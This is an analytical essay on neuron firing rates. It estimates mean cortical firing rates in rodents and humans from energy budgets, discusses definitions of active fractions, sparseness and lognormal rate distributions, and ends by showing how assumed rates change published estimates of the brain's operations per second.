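Most later work builds on *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001), which adds up the energy a typical rodent neuron uses for signalling. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that a spike needs at least 2.88e8 sodium ions to charge the membrane. They multiplied this by four to allow for the overlap between sodium and potassium currents, a factor taken from the squid giant axon. Each ATP molecule pumps out three sodium ions, so the spike itself uses 3.84e8 ATP. Its effects at synapses use another 3.28e8.

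At the budget's assumed average firing rate of 4 Hz, the two costs come to 2.85e9 ATP molecules per neuron per second. Maintaining resting potentials in neurons and glia adds about 4.4e8. Spikes account for 47 percent of the total, the effects of neurotransmitter on receiving neurons for 34 percent, resting potentials for 13 percent and neurotransmitter recycling for 3 percent. The total excludes housekeeping.

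*ATP usage on signaling in rodents*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, quotes a passage that describes 4 Hz as "the upper value of mean rate". Attwell and Laughlin therefore chose a rate from the top of the range they considered and calculated how much energy firing at that rate would use.

Later experiments showed that squid measurements are a poor basis for estimates in mammals. In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) replaced the factor of four with 1.24, which Carter and Bean had measured in the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Alle and colleagues had found a similarly low factor, 1.3, in hippocampal axons. The change reduces the energy used by the spike itself by 69 percent, to about 1.2e8 ATP, and leaves synaptic energy use unchanged. In the revised budget, spikes use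 21 percent of the signalling energy, the effects on receiving neurons 50 percent, and resting potentials 20 percent.

The revised budget still assumes 4 Hz. *Synapses*, a 2022 review, repeats the figure when describing the original budget. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), which simulates a network of spiking neurons, calibrates the network's energy use to Howarth's shares for a cortex firing at 4 Hz. *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024) uses the same energy per spike but multiplies it by the firing rate of its own simulation. None of these papers independently supports the 4 Hz figure.

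We can also work backwards through the budget to estimate the firing rate from measured energy use. Howarth and colleagues cite measurements of 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute in the grey matter of rats (a micromole is 6e17 molecules), and estimate that housekeeping takes 25 to 50 percent. That leaves 16.5 to 37.5 micromoles for signalling. With the revised energy estimates, resting potentials use about 4.1 micromoles, and each additional spike per neuron per second uses another 4.1. The energy left after resting potentials supports a mean rate of about 3 to 8 Hz. So 4 Hz is a reasonable value for a rat, but energy use alone would also allow a rate twice as high.

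### Lennie's estimate for the human cortex

The most influential estimate for people comes from Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*. Lennie adapted Attwell and Laughlin's costs to larger human neurons and derived the rate from the cortex's energy use:

1. The cortex weighs about 475 grams and uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose, it produces 3.4e21 ATP per minute.
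2. Drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump reduce energy use by about half, so the pumps use 1.7e21 ATP per minute.
3. Maintaining resting potentials in neurons and glia takes 1.3e21 of this.
4. The remaining 3.9e20 ATP per minute is available for pumping out the ions that spikes let in.
5. Pumping out the ions from one spike, including those that enter at synapses, takes 2.2e9 ATP.

The cortex has 1.9e10 neurons on Lennie's figures, so the mean firing rate is

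**3.9e20 ÷ (60 × 1.9e10 × 2.2e9) ≈ 0.16 Hz**

or about one spike every six seconds.

Each spike uses more than three times as much energy as the rodent value because Lennie estimates that the average human neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and 10 millimetres of dendrite, 2.5 times as much as in a rodent. It also makes 17,500 synapses, half of which release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. The resulting currents in other neurons account for about half the energy, and conduction along the axon for a third.

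Lennie estimates that a spike uses 2.4e9 ATP in total but uses 2.2e9 in the final step, which AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) regards as a small error. The choice appears to be deliberate. The higher figure includes the 9 percent that goes to releasing and recycling neurotransmitter, which Lennie accounts for separately from the pumps. The energy available for pumping should therefore be divided by the energy each spike requires for pumping, which is 2.2e9 ATP.

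### A small difference between two large numbers

The weak point of the calculation is the subtraction in step 4. The pumps use 1.7e21 ATP per minute, and maintaining resting potentials uses 1.3e21 of that, so a modest error in either figure causes a large error in the difference. If the pumps used 10 percent more energy, the estimated firing rate would rise by more than 40 percent. If resting potentials used 30 percent more, almost nothing would remain for spikes.

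Lennie's supplement gives the rate that results from changing one input at a time, and the paper adds a case that combines several favourable assumptions:

| Assumption | Mean rate (Hz) |
|---|---|
| Lennie's main estimate | 0.16 |
| Pumps use 40% of the energy, not 50% | 0.02 |
| Pumps use 60% | 0.30 |
| Glucose use is 0.60 micromoles per gram per minute, not 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 20% of synaptic events fail to release neurotransmitter, not 50% | 0.12 |
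| 80% fail | 0.24 |
| All axons within the cortex have an insulating sheath | 0.18 |
| Axons and dendrites are 25% thicker | 0.26 |
| The cortex has half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 |
| Several favourable assumptions together | 0.94 |

The first two changes matter most, because published values for the pumps' share of energy range from 40 to 60 percent, and the firing rate changes fifteenfold across that range. The glucose figure of 0.60 is less likely because it is the highest in the literature, but it alone more than triples the rate. The combined case assumes glucose use of 0.50, a pump share of 60 percent, thicker fibres, some insulated axons, and synapses that fail three times out of four.

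Lennie nevertheless writes that no single source of uncertainty has a large effect on the rate. That is fair for the paper's question, which is whether the cortex has enough energy for many neurons to fire strongly at once. The answer is no whether the rate is 0.02 Hz or 0.51 Hz, but brain compute estimates based on those two rates would differ by a factor of 25.

There is also reason to doubt the estimate of the energy left for spikes because Lennie considers the figure for maintaining resting potentials less firm than the others. That figure assumes a less leaky membrane than most experiments have found, as Lennie notes. A leakier membrane would need more energy to maintain, leaving even less for spikes. Since cortical neurons do fire, a calculation that leaves almost no energy for spikes probably overstates one of the other energy needs.

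The estimate is much more reliable as an upper limit. AI Impacts notes that even if signalling used essentially all of the brain's energy, Lennie's rate would be too low by a factor of only about eight, which implies a maximum of about 1.3 Hz. That limit depends on how much energy each spike uses, and AI Impacts is not confident in the scaling from rats. But even if a human spike used no more energy than Howarth's revised figure for a rat, and the cortex used none for resting potentials or housekeeping, the energy supply in Lennie's estimate would support only 6.7 Hz.

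The human cortex therefore cannot sustain average rates in the tens or hundreds of hertz. Lennie calculates that at 100 Hz it would need 79 times its normal energy, and that at 13 Hz it would use more than the whole body normally does. The revised energy estimates would lower these figures, but not enough to make such rates possible.

### Cheaper spikes and newer counts

Lennie scaled up Attwell and Laughlin's figure for the energy used to conduct a spike, so the estimate contains the same squid factor. Replacing that factor with 1.24 reduces the energy for conduction from 9.2e8 to about 2.9e8 ATP and the total energy for pumping from 2.2e9 to about 1.6e9 ATP. Lennie's estimated firing rate then rises only from 0.16 to 0.22 Hz, because synaptic currents account for most of the remaining energy use.

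Other revisions raise the estimated energy per spike again. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* argues that both early budgets probably assumed too little neurotransmitter release, and so underestimated the energy synapses use. If 80 percent of spikes caused release at each synapse, instead of Lennie's 50 percent, the rate would fall to 0.12 Hz with the original estimates of the energy for spikes. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from 2025, agrees that the budgets overestimated the energy for spikes but adds that they may have underestimated the energy for recycling the vesicles that hold neurotransmitter. Release and recycling together account for only 9 percent of the energy per spike in Lennie's budget, so doubling that share would make little difference.

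The estimated number of neurons has changed too. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) gives the human cortex 16 billion neurons instead of Lennie's 19 billion. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) uses the same data and lists a cortex of 633 grams that consumes 0.34 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. This cortex has 14 percent fewer neurons than Lennie's and uses 13 percent more energy.

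The effect of these figures on the estimated firing rate depends on how neurons differ in the heavier cortex. If each neuron uses as much energy as Lennie assumed, except that its spikes take less, the rate is about 0.53 Hz. But the newer figures also imply about 55 percent more tissue per neuron, and Lennie assumed that a given volume of cortex always contains the same amount of membrane and the same number of synapses. On that assumption, each neuron would have 55 percent more of both and use more energy at rest and when it fires, so the rate would be only about 0.08 Hz. The same new data can therefore triple Lennie's estimate or halve it, which is another consequence of the subtraction.

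More recently, Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the human cortex's energy use between communication and computation. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, a commentary on this work, reports that communication uses vastly more energy. This division does not by itself determine how often neurons fire.

### How much energy is left for spikes

Two other groups derived much higher firing rates for the human cortex than Lennie did, mainly because they set aside far less energy for other purposes.

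Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, modelled how sodium builds up in a neuron with each spike and how fast its pumps remove it. Given the thickness of nerve fibres and the volume of grey matter, the model predicts how much glucose the pumps need at each firing rate. The prediction matches measured glucose use at a firing rate of about 1.7 Hz in people and 6.2 Hz in mice.

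Georgiev and colleagues estimated an upper limit of 9.6 Hz on the average firing rate by subtracting the energy used to maintain resting potentials from the cortex's total energy use and assigning the rest to spikes. They used rodent values for the energy that human neurons need to maintain resting potentials. They also assumed that an insulating sheath covers 98 percent of the axon, so that conducting a spike takes very little energy. The sheath may save much less energy than that. In a simulation that Lennie cites, conducting a spike along a fully sheathed axon took 76 percent of the energy needed in a bare one.

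| Estimate | Share for housekeeping | Share for resting potentials | Mean rate (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie | About 50% | 38% | 0.16 |
| Karbowski | None | 5% | 1.7 |
| Georgiev and colleagues | None | 17% | 9.6 (upper limit) |

The evidence on housekeeping favours Lennie. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* that only about half of the brain's energy goes directly to processing information. They blocked housekeeping processes one at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how much less oxygen the tissue used. Renewing the cell's internal scaffolding and making fats used a great deal of energy, while making proteins used little. Young tissue in a dish may differ from an adult brain, but housekeeping clearly uses too much energy to ignore.

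Karbowski's model leaves out housekeeping energy, which raises its estimate of the firing rate, but it also predates the evidence that spikes use little energy, so the estimate is not necessarily too high. In the model, spikes let in 3.4 times the minimum amount of sodium and account for 80 percent of the pumps' energy. If the factor is 1.24 instead, and half of all energy goes to housekeeping, the two corrections cancel and the rate is again about 1.7 Hz.

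The larger disagreement is therefore over resting potentials. Lennie's 38 percent is well above the 15 percent of total energy that Howarth and colleagues give for rat cortex. Lennie's figure is high because he multiplied the rodent energy use per cell by about 2.5 to allow for larger human neurons, although human cortex uses only about a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex. If resting potentials took 15 percent in people too, and the pumps still used half of all energy, Lennie's method would give an average firing rate of 0.48 Hz, or 0.67 Hz if each spike also used less energy.

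Some researchers have tried to measure the share of the cortex's energy that goes to signalling without adding up the energy used by individual processes. AI Impacts quotes a 2001 paper by Laughlin, which cites magnetic resonance studies of how fast the cortex turns over neurotransmitters and other molecules. Those studies suggested that signalling takes 80 percent of the cortex's energy. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports a similar share from later work in rats and people. If 80 percent of Lennie's figure for the energy supply went on spikes and their effects at synapses, the mean rate would be 1.0 Hz, or 1.4 Hz if each spike used less energy. These studies are hard to reconcile with the finding that only half of the energy is for information processing, though part of the conflict may arise because the groups define signalling differently.

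Anaesthesia provides a rough check on Lennie's energy budget. Herculano-Houzel cites reductions of about 45 percent in glucose or oxygen use when anaesthesia causes loss of consciousness. On Lennie's budget, stopping every spike in the cortex would reduce energy use by less than 15 percent. If reduced firing explains the whole drop, spikes and their synaptic effects must use at least 45 percent of the energy. That would support an average firing rate of about 0.6 Hz with Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike, or 0.8 Hz if spikes use less energy. Anaesthetics may also slow other processes in the cell, in which case the rate would be lower, but that effect would have to be large to make the drop consistent with Lennie's budget.

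Together, these calculations suggest that 0.16 Hz is too low, though they do not rule it out. Most of the plausible corrections give 0.2 to 1.7 Hz. This is close to Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 Hz, but suggests that the upper half of that range is more likely than the lower half.

### Energy estimates and recorded rates

In rodents, the energy estimates agree well with recordings. Measured energy use in rats is enough to support average firing rates of about 3 to 8 Hz. Karbowski's figure for mice is 6.2 Hz, close to the 7.4 Hz that O'Connor and colleagues recorded in the barrel cortex. Howarth and colleagues cite recordings from the same area in rats that averaged 3.8 Hz during sleep and 7.8 Hz while the animals ran through a textured environment. Another survey of rodent recordings, in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, gives means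 of 1.5 to 4 Hz. The energy estimates are only partly independent of the recordings, because Attwell and Laughlin's choice of 4 Hz reflected recorded rates. The measurements of energy use, however, did not depend on that choice.

Human neurons should fire less than rat neurons because each spike uses more energy and each neuron has less energy available. Herculano-Houzel compared six species of rodents and primates and found that glucose use per neuron, averaged over the whole brain, varied by only 40 percent. Within the cortex, Georgiev and colleagues calculate 271 picowatts per neuron in people and 485 in rats (a picowatt is a trillionth of a watt). A human cortical neuron therefore has 56 percent as much energy as a rat's, while each of its spikes uses 3.3 times as much by Lennie's figures.

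These ratios give a second estimate of the human firing rate, without the subtraction that makes Lennie's result so unstable. If spikes take the same share of energy in both species, a rat rate of 3 to 8 Hz corresponds to 0.5 to 1.4 Hz in people. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because larger neurons also use more energy at rest. The estimate also depends on Lennie's view that human neurons are much larger than those of rats. Herculano-Houzel's work complicates that view, because it shows that neurons are larger in rodents with larger brains but about the same size across primates.

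Comparisons across species support the same conclusion. Karbowski found that the estimated firing rate falls as grey matter volume increases. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (2025) cites rates for excitatory cortical neurons of about 4.3 Hz in awake, resting rats and 1.15 Hz in people. The human figure is about seven times Lennie's but is within the range of the corrected estimates.

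Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz is near the bottom of the 0.1 to 1.4 Hz range typical of recordings from patients, and the corrected estimates cover most of the rest. The energy estimates and typical recordings in people therefore do not conflict much. The patient studies that found 4 to 7 Hz are harder to reconcile, since firing at those rates throughout the cortex would take more energy than it has on any of the estimates except Georgiev's upper limit. Recording bias can explain part of the gap. The recorded regions may also be more active than average, while the energy estimate covers the whole cortex, including regions that are doing little at the time.

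Average firing rates may differ widely between regions of the cortex. Lennie notes that glucose use in the human visual cortex rises by about 50 percent between darkness and rich, flickering images, and calculates that this would support an average rate of 0.80 Hz there, assuming that cells extract the full 30 ATP from each molecule of the extra glucose. Herculano-Houzel cites more recent measurements in which ATP production rose by only 8 to 12 percent during visual stimulation, which would support about a fifth of the additional firing. The visual cortex may still fire more than other regions, but a stimulus seems to change its average rate less than Lennie thought.

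None of these estimates for the cortex gives the mean rate for the whole brain. About 80 percent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where each neuron uses less than a tenth as much glucose as a cortical neuron. Most are granule cells, and Howarth and colleagues had to assume a rate of 3 Hz for them because nobody had a good measurement. Energy use limits the firing of cortical neurons fairly tightly, but it limits granule cells only loosely. Doubling their assumed rate would increase the predicted signalling energy of the cerebellar cortex by only 17 percent. If housekeeping takes between a quarter and a half of the cerebellar cortex's energy, the measured total is compatible with any granule cell rate from zero to about 7 Hz.

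## How many neurons are active at once

A mean firing rate determines the total number of spikes but not how they are distributed across neurons. An average of 0.16 Hz, Lennie's estimate for the human cortex, could come from a few neurons firing fast or from every neuron firing about once every six seconds. People often describe this distribution with an active fraction, as in the claim that less than 1 percent of the cortex is active at any moment. An active fraction is undefined without a time window and a minimum number of spikes a neuron must fire within it to count as active.

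### Windows and thresholds

Lennie treats ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 Hz, as a strong signal. If active neurons fire at that rate and all the others are silent, then

**active fraction = mean rate ÷ rate of the active neurons**

which is 0.16 ÷ 50, or 1 neuron in 312.

At the opposite extreme, every neuron fires at the same mean rate r, at random moments. In a window of T seconds, each neuron then fires rT spikes on average, and the probability that it fires none is exp(−rT). Therefore

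**share of neurons with at least one spike = 1 − exp(−rT)**

The table gives the share of neurons that fire at least once in windows of different lengths. Both columns use a mean firing rate of 0.16 Hz, and the middle column assumes that the same neurons fire at 50 Hz throughout.

| Time window | 1 in 312 neurons at 50 Hz, the rest silent | All neurons at 0.16 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.016% | 0.016% |
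| 200 milliseconds | 0.32% | 3.1% |
| 1 second | 0.32% | 15% |
| 10 seconds | 0.32% | 80% |
| 1 minute | 0.32% | 99.99% |

The two brains look the same in a one-millisecond snapshot, but over a minute their shares of active neurons differ by a factor of about 300. The threshold for counting a neuron as active matters just as much. If "active" means ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, the active fraction is 1 in 312 in the brain where a few neurons do all the firing and practically zero in the one where all neurons fire alike.

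With 1e14 synapses, a mean firing rate of 0.16 Hz gives 1.6e13 synaptic events per second, whether every neuron fires at 0.16 Hz or 1 neuron in 312 fires at 50 Hz and the rest are silent. The mean rate already includes the inactive neurons, so dividing this figure by 312 to account for them would be a mistake. An estimator can use the active fraction only together with the rate of the active neurons, which gives the same result (1e14 × 1/312 × 50 Hz = 1.6e13 events per second).

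The real cortex lies between these extremes. Lennie notes that neurons in sensory areas often fire a little even when they seem to have no part in a task, which leaves fewer spikes for strong signals. If those neurons fired at 0.1 Hz, only about 1 neuron in 830 could fire at 50 Hz. A higher mean rate would allow more neurons to fire at 50 Hz, between 1 in 250 and 1 in 29 for the corrected energy estimates of 0.2 to 1.7 Hz, if the rest were silent.

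Lennie also estimated that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons in the visual cortex are active during strong stimulation. The lower figure, which Lennie considered more probable, follows from a mean rate of 0.80 Hz. For the higher figure, Lennie assumed that neurons already fire at 3 Hz without a stimulus and that the extra energy supports another 2 Hz, and counted only the additional spikes. Dividing the full 5 Hz by 50 Hz would give 1 in 10, so the active fraction depends on whether background firing is included.

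These are local figures, and the whole cortex could not sustain them. Lennie calculates that if 3 percent of neurons in the busy areas fired at 50 Hz, less than a tenth of the cortex could be busy at once.

### Sparseness across neurons and across stimuli

Neuroscientists who study perception usually ask how many neurons respond to a particular sight or sound. A standard measure of sparseness, a, is the fraction of stimuli that a neuron responds to, counting each response as either present or absent. A low value means sparse activity. If the brain stores U different people and objects, a neuron that responds to only one of them has a = 1/U. In a fully distributed code, each neuron responds to half of them, so a = 1/2.

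The index can describe one neuron or a whole population. Lifetime sparseness is how selective a single neuron is across many stimuli, and population sparseness is how few neurons respond to a single stimulus. Their averages are equal if every neuron receives every stimulus, but the individual values can differ greatly. With 100 neurons and 100 pictures, both measures are 1 percent if each neuron responds only to its own picture. If one neuron responds to every picture and the other 99 to none, each picture still activates 1 percent of the population, but the only neuron that responds is completely unselective.

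Bartho et al. (2009) recorded responses to long tones in the auditory cortex. Whether activity became more or less sparse as the tone continued depended on which mathematical definition of sparseness they used.

The best-known estimate for humans comes from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) analysed recordings of 1,425 units (neurons picked up by an electrode) from 11 patients who looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks and other subjects. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. A unit counted as responding if it fired at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and its firing exceeded the baseline by a set number of standard deviations.

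For each session, they first treated every value of a, the fraction of neurons that respond to a picture, as equally likely between 0 and 1, then calculated each value's probability from the observed responses. The estimates from 34 sessions averaged 0.54 percent with a threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2 percent with a threshold of three. They concluded that a most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, a typical picture activates some 5 million of them at 0.54 percent. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

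Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit, because electrodes miss silent neurons and because familiar pictures may activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the recorded neurons may do something unrelated to recognising objects. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised it from 0.54 to 0.9 percent.

Their model assumes that all neurons are equally selective, which fits the data only partly. At 0.54 percent, an average session should have had 15.9 units that responded to at least one picture and 17.9 pictures that activated at least one unit. The actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. Nearly as many pictures as predicted got a response, but from only about half as many units, which suggests that some neurons respond to many more pictures than others do.

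None of this gives a mean firing rate. If 0.54 percent of neurons fired at 20 Hz in response to a picture and the rest were silent, the mean would be about 0.1 Hz. But the definition of a response excludes spikes that a neuron would have fired anyway. Those spikes also cause synaptic events, which a compute estimate based only on responses would leave out.

### What share of neurons responds to a sound

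Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, measured population sparseness in awake rats. They made juxtacellular recordings, which do not favour active neurons, and estimated the population's response from all the recordings together. They tested many neurons with the same sets of short tones, sweeps in pitch, bursts of noise, and recordings of animals such as a jaguar and a bowhead whale. Many experimenters instead search for the sound that makes a particular neuron fire fastest, which shows what that neuron can do but gives little idea of how many neurons respond to an ordinary sound.

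In a study of rats listening to sounds, a neuron counted as "well-driven" if its firing rate in a 50-millisecond window rose by more than 20 Hz above its baseline. A rise of 20 Hz amounts to one extra spike per window. Fewer than 5 percent of neurons passed this threshold at any instant, regardless of the kind of sound.

The other 95 percent could still have been firing. A neuron that fired steadily at 30 Hz would not count as well-driven, because its rate did not rise. The 145 neurons in the main analysis averaged 4.9 Hz before the tones began. If they all fired at that rate and at random, 22 percent of them would fire at least once in any 50-millisecond window. The true share would be somewhat lower because their rates differed, but still several times higher than 5 percent.

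The same experiment gives different fractions under other definitions of "active". In a typical window, about 10 percent of neurons showed a statistically significant increase in firing, however small. Over all the windows and test sounds, half of the neurons changed their firing significantly at least once. Someone could therefore cite this paper for an active fraction of 5, 10 or 50 percent.

In the first 50 milliseconds of a tone, the minority of neurons that responded strongly raised the average firing rate from 4.9 to 7.0 Hz, an increase of 43 percent, although most neurons' rates hardly changed. Synaptic events would have risen by about the same proportion if the neurons had similar numbers of synapses.

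The 4.9 Hz baseline falls within the 3 to 8 Hz range that measured energy use allows for rats, and is close to the rates from pipette recordings in the barrel cortex of mice. It may slightly overestimate the mean firing rate, because Hromádka and colleagues included only cells that fired at least one spike. They did this to avoid recording from glia by mistake, but it also excluded neurons that stayed silent.

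### A few neurons fire most of the spikes

The rats' neurons fired at very different rates, from less than once in 100 seconds spontaneously to more than 50 Hz in response to a sound. The median spontaneous rate was 2.8 Hz, well below the mean, and the 23 fastest neurons, 16 percent of the sample, fired half of all the spikes. The slow neurons could also fire quickly. Half of all the neurons fired two spikes within 4 milliseconds of each other at some point, so the differences in rate probably came from differences in input.

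Hromádka and colleagues found that the rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. Most neurons fire at low rates, and a small number fire much faster. In *The log-dynamic brain*, Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014) explain that such a distribution can arise when many independent positive influences multiply, whereas adding them would produce a bell curve. Their review reports lognormal or similar distributions for the main excitatory neurons in every cortical region researchers had examined, with rates spanning at least four orders of magnitude.

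Both ends of the distribution of firing rates are uncertain. At the fast end, many studies mix excitatory neurons with inhibitory ones, which fire more. When Buzsáki and Mizuseki removed seven neurons with narrow spikes, probably fast-spiking inhibitory cells, from Hromádka's sample of 145, its distribution became almost identical to those from studies that separate the two types. At the slow end, short recordings miss neurons that rarely fire, and some experimenters discard cells below an arbitrary rate.

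The lognormal curve cannot include a neuron with a rate of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Hromádka and colleagues split each neuron's data by the pitch of the tone and dropped the groups without spikes, which made up nearly a fifth of all groups for spontaneous firing. Levenstein and Okun find that another curve, the gamma distribution, fits the logarithms of firing rates well and allows for an excess of neurons that fire very slowly.

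A worked example shows what this skew does to a compute estimate. Suppose that rates are lognormal with a median of 0.3 Hz and that their natural logarithms have a standard deviation σ of 1.5. The mean is then

**mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2) = 0.3 × exp(1.125) ≈ 0.92 Hz**

The most active tenth of the neurons, those firing above about 2 Hz, produce 59 percent of the spikes, while the slower half produce only 7 percent. Because typical neurons produce so few of the spikes, using the median firing rate underestimates the brain's computing power. With 1e14 synapses and 1 FLOP per synaptic event, the median gives 3e13 FLOP/s, about a third of the correct figure of 9.2e13 FLOP/s, which comes from the mean.

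The error grows quickly as the rates spread out. If σ were 2 instead of 1.5, the mean would be 7.4 times the median. In the upper layers of the barrel cortex, where O'Connor and colleagues recorded a mean 17 times the median, a lognormal distribution would need a σ of about 2.4. The auditory neurons' rates were less spread out, with a mean and median that imply a σ of about 1.1. At that σ, the top 16 percent of neurons should fire slightly more than half of the spikes, which matches the recordings.

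In the same example, the fraction of neurons counted as active depends on the threshold. About 77 percent of the neurons average more than 0.1 Hz, 21 percent more than 1 Hz, and 0.3 percent more than 20 Hz.

It also shows that missing a few very active neurons can distort the mean firing rate as much as missing many quiet ones. An electrode that missed the quietest fifth of the neurons would make the mean 1.24 times too high. A sample that lacked the most active 1 percent, which fire 20 percent of the spikes, would make it too low by the same factor. Without the most active tenth, the mean would fall by more than half, to 0.42 Hz.

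A random sample of 100 neurons has a 37 percent chance of including none of the most active 1 percent, and the standard error of its mean firing rate is 29 percent of the mean. Even if the sample is unbiased, chance alone can make the estimate wrong by a third or more, which is enough to obscure differences between regions or species.

The number of neurons that fire together also varies from moment to moment. Buzsáki and Mizuseki recorded 75 excitatory neurons in a rat's hippocampus and show one burst of activity in which 7 fired and another in which 12 did, or 9 and 16 percent. Across many bursts the share follows a skewed distribution, with many small bursts and a few large ones. An active fraction can therefore vary even when the neurons, the window and the threshold stay the same.

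### Do the same neurons stay active?

Neurons could differ in their average rates because they take turns firing fast, each when a suitable stimulus arrives, or because the same minority fires fast most of the time. Which of these is true affects how researchers should measure the mean. Recording each neuron for longer evens out the differences if neurons take turns over minutes. But if the same neurons stay active for weeks, researchers need a larger sample, because longer recordings cannot make up for missing those neurons.

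Buzsáki and Mizuseki favour the view that rates are relatively fixed. In rats, the same hippocampal neurons tended to fire fastest during sleep, during exploration and in different mazes. *Preconfigured, skewed distribution of firing rates in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex* (2013) found reliable correlations even between familiar and new environments. Buzsáki and Mizuseki's review plots six such comparisons, including some from the cortex of mice and monkeys, with correlation coefficients from 0.46 to 0.91. However, the hippocampal rates are compared on a logarithmic scale spanning several orders of magnitude, so a neuron can change its rate tenfold and still keep roughly the same rank.

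Yassin, Benedetti and colleagues (2010), in *An Embedded Subnetwork of Highly Active Neurons in the Neocortex*, looked for a group of neurons that stays active over time, using mice whose neurons carried a fluorescent marker, fosGFP. A neuron switches on the gene *c-fos* after a period of increased firing, and in these mice the gene's control region also switches on a green protein. The protein takes two or three hours to become visible, so a glowing neuron had been active some hours earlier. About 15 percent of the neurons in layers 2 and 3 glowed.

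They recorded from 12 pairs of neighbouring neurons in anaesthetised mice, one glowing and one not. The glowing neurons fired at 0.25 Hz on average and the others at 0.099 Hz. A similar difference appeared in slices of brain tissue and continued for hours. The glowing neurons were harder to excite with injected current, but they received more excitation and less inhibition from other cells. They also seemed to connect preferentially with each other. The team tested 162 pairs in these mice for direct connections and found six connected pairs, and both neurons glowed in all six.

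Yassin and colleagues conclude that the active group lasts for at least four to seven hours. But if 15 percent of neurons fire at 0.25 Hz and the rest at 0.099 Hz, the active group produces only about 31 percent of the spikes. The glowing marker therefore identifies neurons that are more active than average, and probably misses many of the fastest. The recorded rates apply only to anaesthetised animals.

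The pattern of glowing neurons is partly stable over several days. In *FosGFP expression does not capture a sensory learning-related engram in superficial layers*, Lee, Urban-Ciecko and colleagues (2021) photographed the same glowing neurons in mice every day, under brief anaesthesia. The green protein has a half-life of about six hours, so a neuron must keep making it to stay visible. Most of the neurons remained detectable, and about 80 percent changed in brightness by less than 20 percent from one day to the next.

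But the brightest and dimmest neurons moved towards the middle. After five days in untrained mice, 87 percent of the neurons in the original brightest fifth had dimmed, and 86 percent of those in the dimmest fifth had brightened. Some of this would happen even if the underlying activity never changed, because choosing the brightest cells on one day selects those that happened to be at a high point. Lee and colleagues suggest that slow changes in the network also contribute. Brightness measures firing only indirectly, so these results cannot show how much the neurons' firing rates changed.

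Calcium imaging suggests more turnover. Pérez-Ortega, Alejandre-García and Yuste (2021), in *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles*, followed the same excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice for weeks and found that fewer than half remained active. But a small fall in firing can take a neuron below the imaging's detection threshold, so some neurons that appeared inactive may have slowed only a little. *Activity labeling in vivo using CaMPARI2 reveals intrinsic and synaptic differences* (2021) supports more lasting differences, describing excitatory neurons as regulating their firing around stable averages that differ between cells by orders of magnitude.

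Evidence that neurons keep their relative firing rates is strong over hours and weaker over weeks. Most recordings last minutes or hours, which is too short for fast and slow neurons to switch. A small sample that happens to lack fast neurons will therefore underestimate the mean rate, even if the recording lasts all day.

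## How the assumed rate changes the estimated operations per second

The estimated number of synaptic events per second is proportional to the mean firing rate, so raising the assumed rate from 0.1 Hz, the lowest published value, to 200 Hz, the highest, multiplies the estimate by 2,000. Few of the people who chose these rates explained their choice in detail.

### Thirty years of assumed rates

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 synapse operations per second. The chip designer Carver Mead also used 10 Hz in 1990, and Rahul Sarpeshkar used 7.5 Hz in 1997. Rates then rose to 100 Hz in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and 200 Hz in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate. Later estimates used much lower rates. Sarpeshkar used 5 Hz in 2010, AI Impacts published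 a best guess of 0.1 to 2 Hz in April 2015, the physicist Max Tegmark used 1 Hz in 2017, and Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1 Hz in 2020.

The table lists the inputs, most of which Carlsmith quotes. The last column shows each estimate recalculated with 1e14 synapses and one operation per synaptic event, so only the rate differs.

| Estimate | Synapses | Rate (Hz) | Operations per event | Published result per second | Result if only the rate differs |
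|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e15 |
| Mead, 1990 | 1e16 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e15 |
| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | 4.8e14 | 7.5 | 1 | 3.6e15 | 7.5e14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5e14 | 100 | 5 | 1e17 | 1e16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 | 2e16 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4e14 | 5 | 50 | 6e16 | 5e14 |
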